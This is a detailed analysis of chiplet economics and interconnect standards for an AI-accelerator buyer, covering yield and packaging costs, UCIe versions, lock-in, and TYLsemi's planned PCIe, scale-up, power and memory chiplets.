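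There is less public information on defects. AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* reports that TSMC's 7nm node got down to 0.09 defects per cm² within three quarters of starting volume production, and that 5nm had fewer defects than 7nm at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC later said 2nm had fewer than 3nm, 5nm and 7nm at the same stage. Neither article gives a figure for 3nm. Epoch's yield range for the B200, 40% to 70% on dies of about 800 mm², corresponds to 0.04 to 0.11 defects per cm². The 0.1 used above is near the high end of that range, which favours chiplets.

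Packaging adds to the cost. TSMC's main process for AI accelerators, CoWoS, mounts the dies on an interposer, usually a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch prices a wafer of standard interposers at $12,000. An accelerator with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs an interposer even if all its computing is on one die, so chiplets add only the cost of the extra area. Assuming six stacks of memory and 10% extra space for gaps, the interposer costs about $425 for the single-die version and $505 for the chiplet version, a difference of $80.

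The table below shows each version's silicon cost and the saving left after that $80. The last column is the $40 million of extra fixed cost in TYLsemi's example divided by the remaining saving, as in the break-even rule from the previous section. Wafers on the older node cost $17,500 each, Epoch's figure for 5nm, except in the $30,000 row, where they cost $20,000.

| Newer-node wafer | Defects per cm² | Single die | Chiplet version | Saving after packaging | Chiplets cheaper above |
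| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 0.06 | $402 | $358 | −$36 | never |
| $20,000 | 0.1 | $531 | $416 | $35 | 1.1 million chips |
| $26,000 | 0.1 | $691 | $505 | $106 | 380,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.1 | $797 | $581 | $136 | 295,000 |
| $26,000 | 0.2 | $1,391 | $767 | $544 | 74,000 |

At TYLsemi's own prices, which save $2,400 per chip, the chiplet version would break even at about 17,000 chips. With sourced inputs, our customer's 100,000 chips are enough to break even only in the last row. At that volume and $26,000 per wafer, the chiplet version is cheaper only if there are more than about 0.175 defects per cm². A new node might have that many defects for a while, but a mature one probably wouldn't.

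Chiplets compare less favourably if the chip has no HBM, because the single die can then go into an ordinary package. The chiplet version would still need an interposer costing about $240, which is more than the silicon saving in the first four rows. It could use a cheaper organic base instead, but the links between dies would then take up more area and carry less data. In the case Graening and colleagues modelled, the organic version cost more than the silicon one.

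### What published cost models find

AMD made an early comparison of this kind for its first EPYC server processor, launched in 2017. The processor used four identical dies of 213 mm² instead of a single die of about 777 mm². The four dies took up about 10% more silicon, but AMD put their cost at 59% of the single die's. The simple formulas give the same result assuming about 0.08 defects per cm².

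AMD saved more than TYLsemi's example would because it cut a very large die into quarters, while TYLsemi's example still has a 500 mm² die. AMD's four dies were also identical, so it paid for one design and one set of masks (reticles, one for each layer). If our customer also split its compute die into two 250 mm² halves, the compute silicon would cost $320 instead of $443, at $30,000 per wafer. Whether it can do that depends on the engine. imec warns that blocks are hard to separate if they exchange a lot of data or need it with very little delay.

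*CATCH* found the lowest costs with even smaller dies. Graening and colleagues compared versions of an 800 mm² processor, made of many identical cores, split into between 4 and 64 chiplets. On 3nm, the cheapest version had nine dies of 88 mm². On 40nm, where silicon costs much less, it had four dies of 200 mm². Such a processor is unusually easy to divide because every piece is the same.

The result also depends on a high defect rate. *CATCH* assumes 0.5 defects per cm² and counts 70% of the area on 3nm as vulnerable, which gives 0.35 harmful defects per cm². The rate, which the paper derived from reporting on Intel's 18A process, is several times what TSMC reached on 7nm. Even this rate doesn't reproduce TYLsemi's prices. With $30,000 and $20,000 wafers, the simple formula gives about $4,590 for the single die and $1,720 for the chiplet version, a ratio of 2.7.

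Another experiment in *CATCH* is closer to our customer's situation. Graening and colleagues modelled a package with four dies, assuming that three were already made in such large numbers that their fixed costs hardly mattered. The fourth was new, and they varied how many were made. At low volumes, the new die's fixed cost dominated the cost of the whole system, though the die was only a quarter of the silicon. In TYLsemi's example, the new compute die is more than half of the silicon, and using ready-made chiplets for the rest doesn't remove the cost of designing it.

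*Mozart* (2025), a method for designing accelerators from a shared set of chiplets, also finds that fixed costs become prohibitive at small volumes. *NoP Generator* (2026), which designs the connections between chiplets, adds that a failed assembly step costs more when the parts already joined are more valuable. Both take much of their cost model from *CATCH*, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation.

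### Costs and savings the formulas leave out

Logic dies are a small part of what an AI accelerator costs to make. Epoch AI estimated that in the last quarter of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of component costs across the major AI chips, packaging for 15% and logic dies for 13%. At those proportions, a 27% saving on logic dies would reduce component costs by about 3.5%.

TYLsemi's single-die price also looks high compared with the manufacturing cost of a complete Nvidia H200, which Epoch AI puts at $3,480, including 141 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether TYLsemi's prices include memory, but the chiplet version's $600 price can hardly include much.

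Splitting a chip also means more testing. imec notes that engineers have to check each chiplet by itself and then again in the finished package, along with the links between dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *With Chiplets, What Role Does Economics Play?* gives the example of a chip split into ten different chiplets, which requires ten sets of masks and ten kinds of wafer, with separate inspection and test steps for each. TYLsemi's design has far fewer kinds of die, so this is less of a problem.

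Tests also miss some faults, and one bad die can spoil a package of good ones. Graening and colleagues found that weak testing was very expensive for a package with 16 dies. The risk is smaller for TYLsemi's five dies. If tests catch 95% of faulty dies, the formula in *CATCH* implies that about 5% of packages would contain at least one bad die. The figure for the single-die version is almost the same, because a large die is more likely to be faulty.

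The links between dies also take up area on both dies they connect. *Chiplets*, by Graening, Pal and Gupta, identifies these links and the cost of assembly as the main reasons not to make dies too small. At $30,000 per wafer, every 10 mm² of link circuits would add about $15 to the cost of our customer's compute die. TYLsemi's 500 mm² may already include this area.

Selling partly defective dies could matter more than any of this. An AI accelerator usually has many copies of the same arithmetic engine. If a defect ruins one copy, the manufacturer can switch it off and sell the chip with slightly less computing power. The manufacturer can also include a few spare copies from the start. Suppose our customer can use half of the dies that would otherwise be scrapped. At $30,000 per wafer, the cost of the single die falls from $797 to $529, and the cost of the chiplet version falls from $581 to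 $473. The saving from using chiplets drops from $216 to $56, which is less than the extra cost of packaging.

Alphawave Semi, the founders' former employer, acknowledged this limit in its own marketing. Its *Interconnect, D2D Communication and I/O Chiplets* says chiplets save the most in large dies "with minimal redundancy". A matrix-multiplication engine made of repeated blocks has a lot of redundancy if our customer designed it so that blocks can be switched off, so splitting it should save less.

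### Reusing the I/O chiplets

Design reuse is a better argument for TYLsemi's chiplets than yield. Gupta told SiliconANGLE that the savings come from reusing pre-validated building blocks and packaging expertise. TechInsights' *Solving the Chiplet Design Jigsaw Puzzle* (2025) also names design reuse as the key driver for chiplets. If TYLsemi designs an I/O chiplet once and sells it to ten customers, each has to cover only a tenth of its development cost. A customer that buys a finished chiplet also skips most of the work of fitting a licensed circuit design into its own single-die layout and verifying the result.

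*Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) defines the fixed cost of a chiplet design as the fixed costs of all its chiplets plus the fixed cost of integrating them. Reusing chiplets reduces our customer's share of the chiplet costs but not of the integration cost. For example, *Mozart* counts the design and prototyping of the package and interposer as fixed costs, and our customer would have to pay for these itself.

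Suppose that I/O and other common functions make up 40% of the development cost of a single-die chip, and that integrating chiplets adds 15%. Both percentages are invented. If k designs share the chiplets equally, each customer's development cost falls by:

40% × (1 − 1/k) − 15%

| Designs sharing the chiplets | Change in each customer's development cost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% higher |
| 2 | 5% lower |
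| 4 | 15% lower |
| 10 | 21% lower |

Even with unlimited sharing, the saving couldn't exceed 25%. To halve development costs with ten designs, the I/O and other common circuits would have to make up about 72% of the original cost. If our customer's compute circuits take up 500 mm² in either version, the common circuits occupy only 200 mm² of the single die, or 29%. To reach 72% of the cost, they would have to cost about six and a half times as much per square millimetre to develop as the compute circuits.

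That is possible. *CATCH* treats analog circuits as the most expensive kind to design, and licences for the fastest links may cost a lot. Our customer has also already written the RTL for its engine, so I/O will make up a larger share of its remaining costs. Such a customer could save half, but only with an unusual division of costs and several other buyers.

A smaller saving could still make chiplets the better choice. If chiplets cut the $50 million of other costs in TYLsemi's single-die example by 21%, to $39.5 million, our customer would pay about $140 million for 100,000 chips instead of $162 million. This assumes a $26,000 wafer, 0.1 defects per cm² and the packaging costs above. Half of the 13% saving would come from development. Memory would cost the same in both versions, so including it would lower the percentage.

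This calculation assumes that TYLsemi charges each customer only what the chiplets cost to make, plus a share of the development cost. In practice, it needs to make a profit. If it charged $300 for the four I/O chiplets, which cost about $120 to make in this example, the customer's saving would fall from $22 million to $4 million. The supplier of a single-die chip would also want a profit.

Reuse also changes which volumes suit chiplets. In the first row of the earlier table, with $20,000 wafers and few defects, the chiplet version costs $36 more per chip. But if reuse saves $10.5 million in development, the chiplet version is cheaper overall for orders below about 290,000 chips and more expensive above that. Chiplets would then best suit small and medium-sized orders like our customer's, which is the reverse of what we would infer from the implied costs in TYLsemi's illustration.

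The saving could be larger for a second chip. A company that moves a single-die design to a newer node has to redo its I/O circuits, whereas one with chiplets can replace only the compute die. Gupta gave SiliconANGLE the example of Meta, which built four custom AI chips on a chiplet-based platform. Meta could spread the cost of the common parts over its own designs. Our customer is planning only one chip, so it needs TYLsemi to find other buyers for the same chiplets.

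## Making dies from different suppliers work together

Our customer now has a compute die and several I/O chiplets to put in one package. On a single die, the engine and the I/O circuits would exchange data over ordinary on-chip wires, and one team would be responsible for both ends. Between separate dies, each signal leaves through a tiny metal bump, crosses a short wire in the package and enters the other die through another bump. The link has to carry terabits per second without using much power or space. It also has to catch errors, and both dies have to interpret the data the same way.

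UCIe is an open specification for such links. More than 150 companies, including Intel, AMD, TSMC and Nvidia, have joined the consortium that publishes it, according to Peddie (2026) in *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets*.

### The three layers of UCIe

The physical layer covers the bumps, wires and electrical signals. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) explains that the wires come in modules. A module has 64 data lanes in each direction in an advanced package and 16 in a standard one, which has no interposer. A clock signal travels alongside the data so that the receiving die reads each bit at the right time. A slower side channel carries set-up messages. When the power comes on, the dies run a training sequence that adjusts the timing, and they can route data around a broken wire.

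The adapter sits above the physical layer, where it negotiates settings with the other die and detects errors. The sending die usually groups data into units of 256 bytes and adds a check number calculated from the contents. The receiving die repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the sender transmits the unit again.

*UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) permits an error rate of one bit in a trillion at UCIe's top speed of 64 gigabits per second per lane. In each direction, a 64-lane module carries about 4.1 trillion bits per second, so it could produce about four errors every second. At 48 gigabits per second, the limit is a thousand times stricter, which allows about one error every five minutes.

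The protocol layer defines how the dies interpret the data. UCIe can carry PCIe, the usual connection between a processor and other devices in a server, or CXL, a related standard that lets devices share memory. It also has a "streaming" option for other protocols, including AXI and CHI, which designers use inside chips. Designers can bypass the adapter in raw mode, but then they have to handle errors themselves.

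All this adds little delay. Das Sharma and colleagues, who work at Intel and AMD, put the round trip through the link circuits at about 3 nanoseconds for memory traffic.

### Versions and speeds

Engineers give lane speeds in gigatransfers per second (GT/s). A UCIe lane carries one bit per transfer, so 32 GT/s is 32 gigabits per second.

| Version | Released | Top speed per lane | Main additions |
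| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2022 | 32 GT/s | the basic layers, for standard and advanced packages |
| 1.1 | August 2023 | 32 GT/s | monitoring for cars, error handling for streaming protocols |
| 2.0 | August 2024 | 32 GT/s | vertically stacked dies, shared testing and management |
| 3.0 | August 2025 | 64 GT/s | faster lanes, common ways to load firmware and handle overheating |
| 4.0 | November 2026 | 64 GT/s | a memory protocol, security features, an optional low-power mode |

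UCIe 3.0 is compatible with all earlier versions, according to the UCIe Consortium (2025), so a newer die can fall back to a speed that an older one supports.

UCIe 4.0 came out on 12 November 2026. TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration* gives the new memory protocol's bandwidth as about 2.5 terabytes per second per millimetre of die edge. This is close to the bandwidth of version 3.0's fastest lanes multiplied by the protocol's 93.75% efficiency, so the protocol seems to get its bandwidth from the existing wires.

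New versions of UCIe take years to reach products. In *UCIe 3.0 Spec Released with Big Speed Up for Chiplets*, ServeTheHome guessed that the first UCIe designs would appear in 2026, because a chip takes three to four years to design. By the same reasoning, chips built around version 4.0 would arrive in about 2029 or 2030, when TYLsemi hopes its customers' processors will reach the market. Gupta didn't tell Tom's Hardware which version the company's chiplets will use.

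### How much edge a PCIe chiplet needs

The bumps for a link sit along the edge of a die, where space is limited. Engineers therefore compare links by how much bandwidth they provide per millimetre of edge.

UCIe's published bandwidth figures count both directions. At 32 GT/s, a 64-lane module carries 64 × 32 × 2 = 4,096 gigabits per second, or 512 gigabytes per second. The module is 0.389 mm wide, so it carries 1,317 gigabytes per second per millimetre. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) gives the same figure. Das Sharma and colleagues give 658 for this module, apparently because they counted only one direction, though their figure for standard packages counts both. A customer comparing suppliers' numbers should first check whether each counts one direction or both.

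TYLsemi's first product is due to be a chiplet with 32 lanes of PCIe 7.0, each running at 128 gigabits per second. (Converge Digest gives the same speed for CXL 4.0.) The calculation is:

32 × 128 = 4,096 gigabits per second each way = 512 gigabytes per second each way

512 × 2 ÷ 1,317 = 0.78 mm

The chiplet therefore needs two modules on its edge and two on the compute die's edge. PCIe and UCIe both use some of their bits for error checking and headers, and this calculation assumes the two overheads roughly cancel out.

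| Package | Lane speed | Gigabytes per second per mm | Edge needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 32 GT/s | 224 | 4.6 mm |
| Standard | 64 GT/s | 370 | 2.8 mm |
| Advanced | 32 GT/s | 1,317 | 0.78 mm |
| Advanced | 64 GT/s | 2,634 | 0.39 mm |

Version 4.0 also has a denser bump layout for standard packages, which would reduce the 2.8 mm to about 2.3 mm.

In an advanced package, the link uses little of our customer's silicon and power. Two modules take up about 0.8 mm² on each die, which is about 34 cents' worth of silicon at $30,000 per wafer, before allowing for defects and waste at the wafer's edge. At UCIe's target of 0.3 picojoules per bit, running the link at full speed takes about 2.5 watts, compared with the 3,000 watts the whole accelerator may draw.

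Finding room for the chiplets themselves could be harder. Wires between dies in an advanced package have to be shorter than 2 mm, so each chiplet has to sit right next to the compute die. Four square chiplets of 100 mm² each would take up 40 mm of its edge. Das Sharma and colleagues expect the interface for one stack of HBM4, the latest high-bandwidth memory, to take up 8 mm, so six stacks would need another 48 mm. A square 500 mm² die has a perimeter of about 89 mm, which would leave only about 1 mm free. The designers could use longer, narrower chiplets or let some stick out past the corners, but they would have to plan this before fixing the compute die's layout.

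### The argument over lock-in

Broadcom and Marvell reserve their fast link technology, which may connect packages as well as dies, for their own custom-chip customers. A customer can become dependent on a supplier for either kind of link. Gupta told Nellis that proprietary lock-in was "a short-term game" that let suppliers squeeze customers and was unhealthy for the market. Gupta also told SiliconANGLE that TYLsemi's customers wouldn't be locked in, because its chiplets follow standards. This position suits a new company with no established technology to protect, but the economic argument behind it is sound.

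If moving to another supplier would cost our customer $20 million, including any redesign of the compute die, and the customer needs 100,000 more chips, the current supplier can overcharge by up to $200 per chip before it makes sense to leave. This limit is the switching cost divided by the number of chips, so if an open link reduces the switching cost to $5 million, the limit falls to $50. For an order of a million chips, the limits would be $20 and $5. (Both switching costs are invented.) Lock-in can therefore cost the smaller buyers TYLsemi wants to serve the most per chip.

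This only works if another supplier sells a suitable chiplet. If only TYLsemi does, our customer can't switch suppliers, however open the link is.

### The case for proprietary links

Chipmakers used proprietary links between dies before UCIe was introduced in 2022. AMD, for example, launched its four-die EPYC processor in 2017. Gupta acknowledged to Tom's Hardware that most chiplet designs have used proprietary interfaces. A company that controls both dies gains little from making them compatible with other suppliers' dies.

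It can also adopt a faster design without waiting for a committee. In the early days of UCIe, the startup Eliyan developed a circuit that sent 32 gigabits per second in both directions over the same wire, according to Moyer's *Eliyan Doubles UCIe Bandwidth*. A standard UCIe lane carries data in only one direction. Eliyan's approach could halve the number of wires or let some designs use a cheaper package.

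UCIe has since doubled its top speed, which partly supports Gupta's "short-term" argument. But the Eliyan circuit was due in 2023, and UCIe didn't reach 64 GT/s until August 2025. Those two years could be most of a product's life for a company that needed the bandwidth in the meantime.

Gupta's former employer, Alphawave, also moved ahead of the standard. In late 2024, it announced a 64-gigabit UCIe circuit, when the standard stopped at 32, according to TechPowerUp. It had already taped out a 36-gigabit version, a speed that still isn't on UCIe's list. Circuits like these can presumably fall back to a standard speed when they connect to another company's die, but they need a matching circuit at the other end to reach the advertised speed.

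Matched dies can also use less power. UCIe 4.0's optional low-power mode cuts the link's consumption by 30% to 80% at 64 GT/s, but Peddie notes that both dies need similar process generations, shared voltage supplies and a connection shorter than about 5 mm. It's unclear whether TYLsemi's plan to combine 2nm computing with 3nm I/O would qualify. Even if it did, our customer would save little power. At 64 GT/s, four links like the one above would use about 16 watts, so the mode would save between 5 and 13 watts out of 3,000.

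Responsibility for faults probably matters more to our customer than any of this. If a package fails its tests, a company that designed both ends of the link has to find the problem, but two companies that designed one end each can blame each other. Our customer has no experienced chip engineers to settle the argument. The customer could get the same protection with an open link by making TYLsemi responsible for the whole package, but it would then be relying on one supplier again.

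A third option is NVLink Fusion, a programme Nvidia announced in May 2025 that lets other companies connect their custom chips to NVLink. NVLink is Nvidia's proprietary link for making the accelerators in a rack work as one machine. The customer's compute die connects over UCIe, an open link, to a chiplet in the same package that converts the data to NVLink. Our customer would depend on Nvidia, whose GPUs it had decided not to buy, but it would get a rack connection that Nvidia already uses in its own systems and might not need TYLsemi's scale-up chiplet.

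### Where the standard is still incomplete

Gupta told Tom's Hardware that UCIe had defined the electrical interface very well but that the ecosystem was "still maturing at the protocol level". Two dies can meet the standard and still not work together. If one uses AXI over the streaming option and the other uses CHI, the receiving die can't interpret the data, even if every bit arrives correctly. The designers also have to agree on things like memory addresses and what happens when one die restarts.

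For memory alone, Das Sharma and colleagues described five ways to carry traffic over UCIe's electrical signals. Some put the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, on the compute die, and others put it on a separate die next to the memory. A compute die designed for one arrangement wouldn't work with a memory chiplet designed for another. UCIe 4.0, which came four years after version 1.0, now defines a standard protocol with the controller on the memory side.

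Chiplets from different companies may also have different temperature limits and sensors, as Das Sharma points out. If one overheats, the whole package may need to slow down, so version 3.0 added a shared wire that any chiplet can use to trigger the slowdown. Version 3.0 also defined a way for one chiplet to load firmware into others that can't start without it. Version 4.0 added protection against a chiplet sending false information about its condition.

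Because of these gaps, Gupta said, TYLsemi may sometimes have to provide the UCIe circuit on the customer's die as well. That would suit our customer, which has no such circuit. TYLsemi could test the two ends together and take responsibility for both. But if our customer puts the engine on 2nm and the chiplet is on 3nm, TYLsemi needs a working UCIe circuit on each node. It could possibly get these from the link-design subsidiary of its investor Egis.

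A successful product built this way would show that TYLsemi's circuits work with each other, but it would be much weaker evidence that our customer could later replace the chiplet with a competitor's.

### Evidence that parts from different companies work together

Companies often use the word "interoperable" for three different things: a die that meets the standard, two companies' dies that work together, and a market in which customers can swap one supplier's part for another's.

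There is good evidence that individual circuits work. TechPowerUp reported that in 2024 Alphawave got a 3nm UCIe circuit running at 24 gigabits per second per lane in one of TSMC's advanced packages. Its stated bandwidth of 8 terabits per second per millimetre matches the standard's figure for that speed. Design & Reuse's *Racyics UCIe PHY IP for GlobalFoundries 22FDX reaches silicon* announced another working circuit in October 2026, on a much older process. Rea and Choudhary's August 2025 summary of the industry's support also cited companies offering UCIe circuits and the tools for checking them.

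UCIe 2.0 introduced a programme for testing designs against a common reference, according to TechSpot. This saves a lot of work, because ten compute dies and ten chiplets make 100 possible pairs but only 20 designs to check. However, two designs that pass can still handle an optional feature in incompatible ways if the reference didn't test it.

Someone has to put two dies in the same package to find out whether they work together. Intel did this in September 2023 with a test chip called Pike Creek. It connected a die made on Intel's 3nm-class process to a TSMC-made die containing a UCIe circuit from Synopsys, a supplier of licensed designs. The dies came from different factories and had link circuits from different designers, which is close to what our customer would need. But Intel built Pike Creek as a demonstration, and one successful pair doesn't show that others will work, or how reliable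 they would be when made in volume.

AMD announced in 2026 that its Versal RF chips, which process radio signals, would support up to four UCIe links in standard packages and two in advanced ones. It expects production chiplets to be available in the fourth quarter of 2027 and suggests combining them with other companies' AI accelerators, processors or radio circuits. The chiplets will use UCIe 1.1, which will be more than four years old by then. AMD's announcement doesn't include results from tests with another company's die. The company plans to add UCIe to more chips "as the market matures".

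Gupta said UCIe was moving into production at hyperscalers, but didn't name any products. If a hyperscaler designs both dies itself, its success would be evidence that UCIe is reliable, but our customer wouldn't learn much from it about combining parts from different suppliers.

A market in swappable chiplets would require at least two companies to sell parts that do the same job, with compatible bumps, protocols and firmware. People in the industry still describe this as a goal. In October 2025, Arm gave the Open Compute Project, a group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, a common scheme for dividing a processor into chiplets. The announcement described this as progress "toward a chiplet marketplace". TYLsemi also plans to support UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators. Specifications that work with UCIe 3.0 have been published, but StorageNewsletter reported that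 UALink's interoperability and compliance programmes were still to come.

Some suppliers are more critical of UCIe. YorChip (2025) called UCIe's versions for different kinds of packaging incompatible and "a major roadblock" to an open chiplet economy, because a chiplet costs millions of dollars to develop and each version reaches only some of the buyers. YorChip was promoting a circuit designed to work with several kinds of package, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But our customer does have to choose the package before choosing chiplets, and that choice would rule some chiplets out.

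Andy Nightingale of Arteris, which sells the connections used inside chips, raised a broader objection in *The Real Architecture Behind Chiplets*, published by Design & Reuse on 26 November 2026. He argued that companies making the most advanced AI processors rarely start by designing chiplets. They design the whole system and then decide how to divide it. A ready-made chiplet would suit such a company only if its boundaries happened to match the company's own divisions. PCIe is probably one of the easier functions to separate, because the PCIe standard already defines what the connection has to do.

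Gupta said TYLsemi could "potentially" include other companies' UCIe chiplets in its packages, but its focus is on its own. Before our customer counts on switching suppliers, it should ask to see TYLsemi's chiplet working with another supplier's UCIe circuit, at the speed and in the type of package the customer plans to use. TYLsemi can't run that test on the finished chiplet until it has samples.

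## The ready-made chiplets for connectivity, power and memory

TYLsemi has said the most about its first planned part, the PCIe chiplet. The others are at earlier stages.

| Part | Job | Details announced | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TYL.IO PCIe | connects the processor to its server | 32 lanes of PCIe 7.0 or CXL, on 3nm | second half of 2027 |
| TYL.IO Scale | connects the accelerators in a rack | about 72 lanes, for UALink and ESUN | after the PCIe part |
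| TYL.IO EIC | runs optical links | purpose only | no date |
| TYL.Power | converts power inside the package | 16nm, with embedded inductors and capacitors | 2027 |
| TYL.Mem | connects memory | none | no date |

When TYLsemi said in July that the TYL.IO family supports PCIe, ESUN and UALink "today", it can only have meant designs.

### The PCIe and CXL chiplet

Our customer's accelerator can't do anything until a server's main processor sends it a program and data over PCIe. A PCIe connection consists of lanes, each with one pair of wires for sending and another for receiving. A PCIe 7.0 lane is twice as fast as a PCIe 6.0 lane, according to All About Circuits.

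CXL uses the same wires as PCIe, which works best for moving large blocks of data from one device to another. With CXL, a processor can also read or change a few bytes in another device's memory as if that memory were its own, and the hardware keeps any copies consistent.

Gupta told Tom's Hardware that the chiplet takes over the PCIe functions of a large server processor, and that TYLsemi is talking to companies developing Arm and RISC-V server processors. The chiplet may suit those companies better than it suits our customer. An accelerator usually has 16 lanes to its server, so our customer would have to find a use for the chiplet's other 16, perhaps a network card. Server processors need many more lanes. AMD's EPYC 9005 has 128, the number four of these chiplets would provide. The four I/O chiplets in TYLsemi's cost illustration would therefore make sense for a server processor, while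 an accelerator would more likely need one PCIe chiplet and one or two of the larger scale-up parts.

The chiplet will arrive early in the adoption of its standard, PCIe 7.0. Marvell (2026) announced what it called the first 260-lane PCIe 6.0 switch only in March, and Carroll reported that customers would get samples in the third quarter. PCIe devices fall back to the fastest speed both ends support, so in a PCIe 6.0 server TYLsemi's chiplet would carry 256 gigabytes per second each way, half its maximum. This shouldn't matter much by the time our customer's chip goes on sale, but testing could be harder in 2027 because there may be little PCIe 7.0 equipment to test against.

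Marvell also promotes its PCIe switch as a way to connect accelerators to each other. One switch could connect 16 accelerators with 16 lanes each, and each accelerator could exchange 128 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is about a fourteenth of the bandwidth TYLsemi plans for its scale-up chiplet, but it might be enough if our customer's models fit on one or two accelerators. The customer could then use the PCIe chiplet's spare lanes and do without the scale-up chiplet.

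### Alphawave's chiplet of 2024

Gupta has announced a similar product before. On 13 June 2024, Alphawave Semi (2024) said it had taped out the industry's first off-the-shelf I/O chiplet to support several connection standards. Gupta said customers could "quickly and easily mix and match" their own processors with Alphawave's chiplets for I/O or memory expansion.

| | Alphawave, 2024 | TYLsemi's first part |
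| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | TSMC 7nm | TSMC 3nm |
| Lanes | up to 16 | 32 |
| Standards | PCIe 6.0, CXL 3.x, 800-gigabit Ethernet | PCIe 7.0, CXL |
| PCIe bandwidth each way | 1.0 terabits per second | 4.1 terabits per second |

Alphawave advertised up to 1.6 terabits per second, the combined speed of two 800-gigabit Ethernet ports. Sixteen lanes of PCIe 6.0 carry only about 1.0 terabit per second. With twice as many lanes, each running twice as fast, TYLsemi's part would have four times the PCIe bandwidth of its predecessor.

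Alphawave Semi's announcement didn't name a buyer or give a production date, so it isn't evidence of demand. The company also announced an I/O chiplet for Rebellions, a South Korean maker of AI accelerators, so at least one company like our customer wanted to buy this kind of part. But if Alphawave adapted the chiplet for Rebellions, the deal was closer to custom design than to selling a standard product.

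The difference matters because TYLsemi's savings depend on selling the same chiplet many times. Our customer should ask Gupta how many companies bought the 2024 chiplet unchanged, and how many companies' products it has shipped in.

### Linking the accelerators in a rack

Large AI models don't fit on one accelerator. Engineers split the matrix multiplications across several, which must exchange partial results many times for every word the model produces. An ordinary data-centre network is too slow for this, so the accelerators in a rack also have a separate, much faster network, called the scale-up link. Nvidia's version is NVLink, and TYLsemi's second connectivity chiplet will support two open alternatives, UALink and ESUN.

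UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) comes from a consortium whose backers include AMD, Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. APNIC (2025) describes it as a "memory-semantic" link, meaning one accelerator can read or write another's memory without first packing the data into a network message. The first version runs at 200 gigabits per second per lane and connects up to 1,024 accelerators, according to the UALink Consortium's *Specifications*.

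Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026) reported that UALink 2.0 came out on 7 April 2026. No hardware based on version 1.0 had reached the market by then. The main addition is in-network compute, which lets the switches between accelerators do some of the arithmetic. Suppose 72 accelerators have each calculated part of a sum and all of them need the total. In a common method, they pass data around a ring, each sending nearly twice as much data as it started with. If the switch does the adding, each accelerator sends its data only once. With 1 gigabyte of data per accelerator and a link that carries 1.8 terabytes per second, sending it takes about 0.6 milliseconds instead of 1.1.

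The release also included a specification for UALink chiplets. The UALink Consortium's *Ultra Accelerator Link Consortium Publishes Four Specifications* says this specification standardises the chiplets' interfaces, form factors, flow control and management. If TYLsemi follows it, our customer would have a better chance of replacing the chiplet with a competitor's. The company has promised UALink support, but its launch material didn't mention the chiplet specification.

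ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) is an Open Compute Project effort to adapt Ethernet, the standard data-centre network, to the same job. Ordinary Ethernet switches may discard data when overloaded, and the sender must then resend it, which takes too long when dozens of accelerators are waiting. Broadcom had already published its own scale-up version of Ethernet in 2025 and wanted the Open Compute Project to standardise it, according to APNIC.

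### Ethernet gains on UALink

A scale-up link needs switches, and native UALink has just lost an important supplier of them. Marvell's video *The Switch Roadmap Diversifies* shows that the company had been planning switches for both standards. Lightwave's *Marvell bolsters UALink switching portfolio with XConn Technologies deal* reported that when Marvell agreed to buy the switch maker XConn, its chief executive, Matt Murphy, said the deal would "expand our UALink scale-up switch team". But on 4 December, Shilov (2026) reported in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* that Marvell had abandoned native UALink switches. It will concentrate on ESUN and on UALink-over-Ethernet, which puts UALink messages inside Ethernet packets so that Ethernet switches can carry them.

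AMD, one of UALink's main backers, is also using the Ethernet version in the first systems built around its Helios rack. Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could hurt performance. One drawback is that a standard Ethernet packet needs about 38 bytes of overhead for addresses, error checking and spacing. If a packet carries 64 bytes of data, only 63% of the link's capacity is used for data. With 256 bytes, the share rises to 87%. Designers can reduce the waste by putting several messages in one packet or shortening the header.

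TYLsemi's choice of both standards looks sensible. They can share the circuits that send the signals, because UALink's electrical layer comes from Ethernet. But the logic behind those circuits is different, and TYLsemi can't change it after tape-out unless it's programmable. Our customer needs to know whether "UALink" on the product list means the native version, the Ethernet version or both. A chiplet that supported only the native version could leave the customer with few switches to choose from.

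Ethernet switches are easier to find. Marvell's Teralynx T100 supports ESUN and has up to 512 ports, according to The Register's *Marvell enters the AI network fray with 102.4 Tbps switch silicon*. If our customer puts 72 accelerators in a rack and each has 72 lanes, the rack needs 5,184 ports. Twelve T100s would be enough, with six lanes from every accelerator going to each switch. All 100,000 accelerators would need about 16,700 switch chips. A customer that chose TYLsemi to avoid depending on Broadcom or Marvell might therefore end up buying switches from one of them, though an Ethernet switch would be easier to replace than the company that designed its processor.

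### 72 lanes and 14 terabytes per second

Gupta told Tom's Hardware that the scale-up chiplet would be considerably larger than the PCIe one, with around 72 lanes. The article gives its bandwidth as approximately 14 TB/s, or terabytes per second, which is almost certainly a mistake for terabits:

72 × 200 gigabits per second = 14.4 terabits per second = 1.8 terabytes per second each way

To reach 14 terabytes per second, each lane would have to carry about 1,560 gigabits per second. TYLsemi describes the circuits as "224G+" SerDes. 224G is a class of circuit that carries about 200 gigabits of data per second and uses the rest of its signal for error correction and similar overhead. Even if the 14 terabytes counted both directions, each lane would have to carry almost four times that rate.

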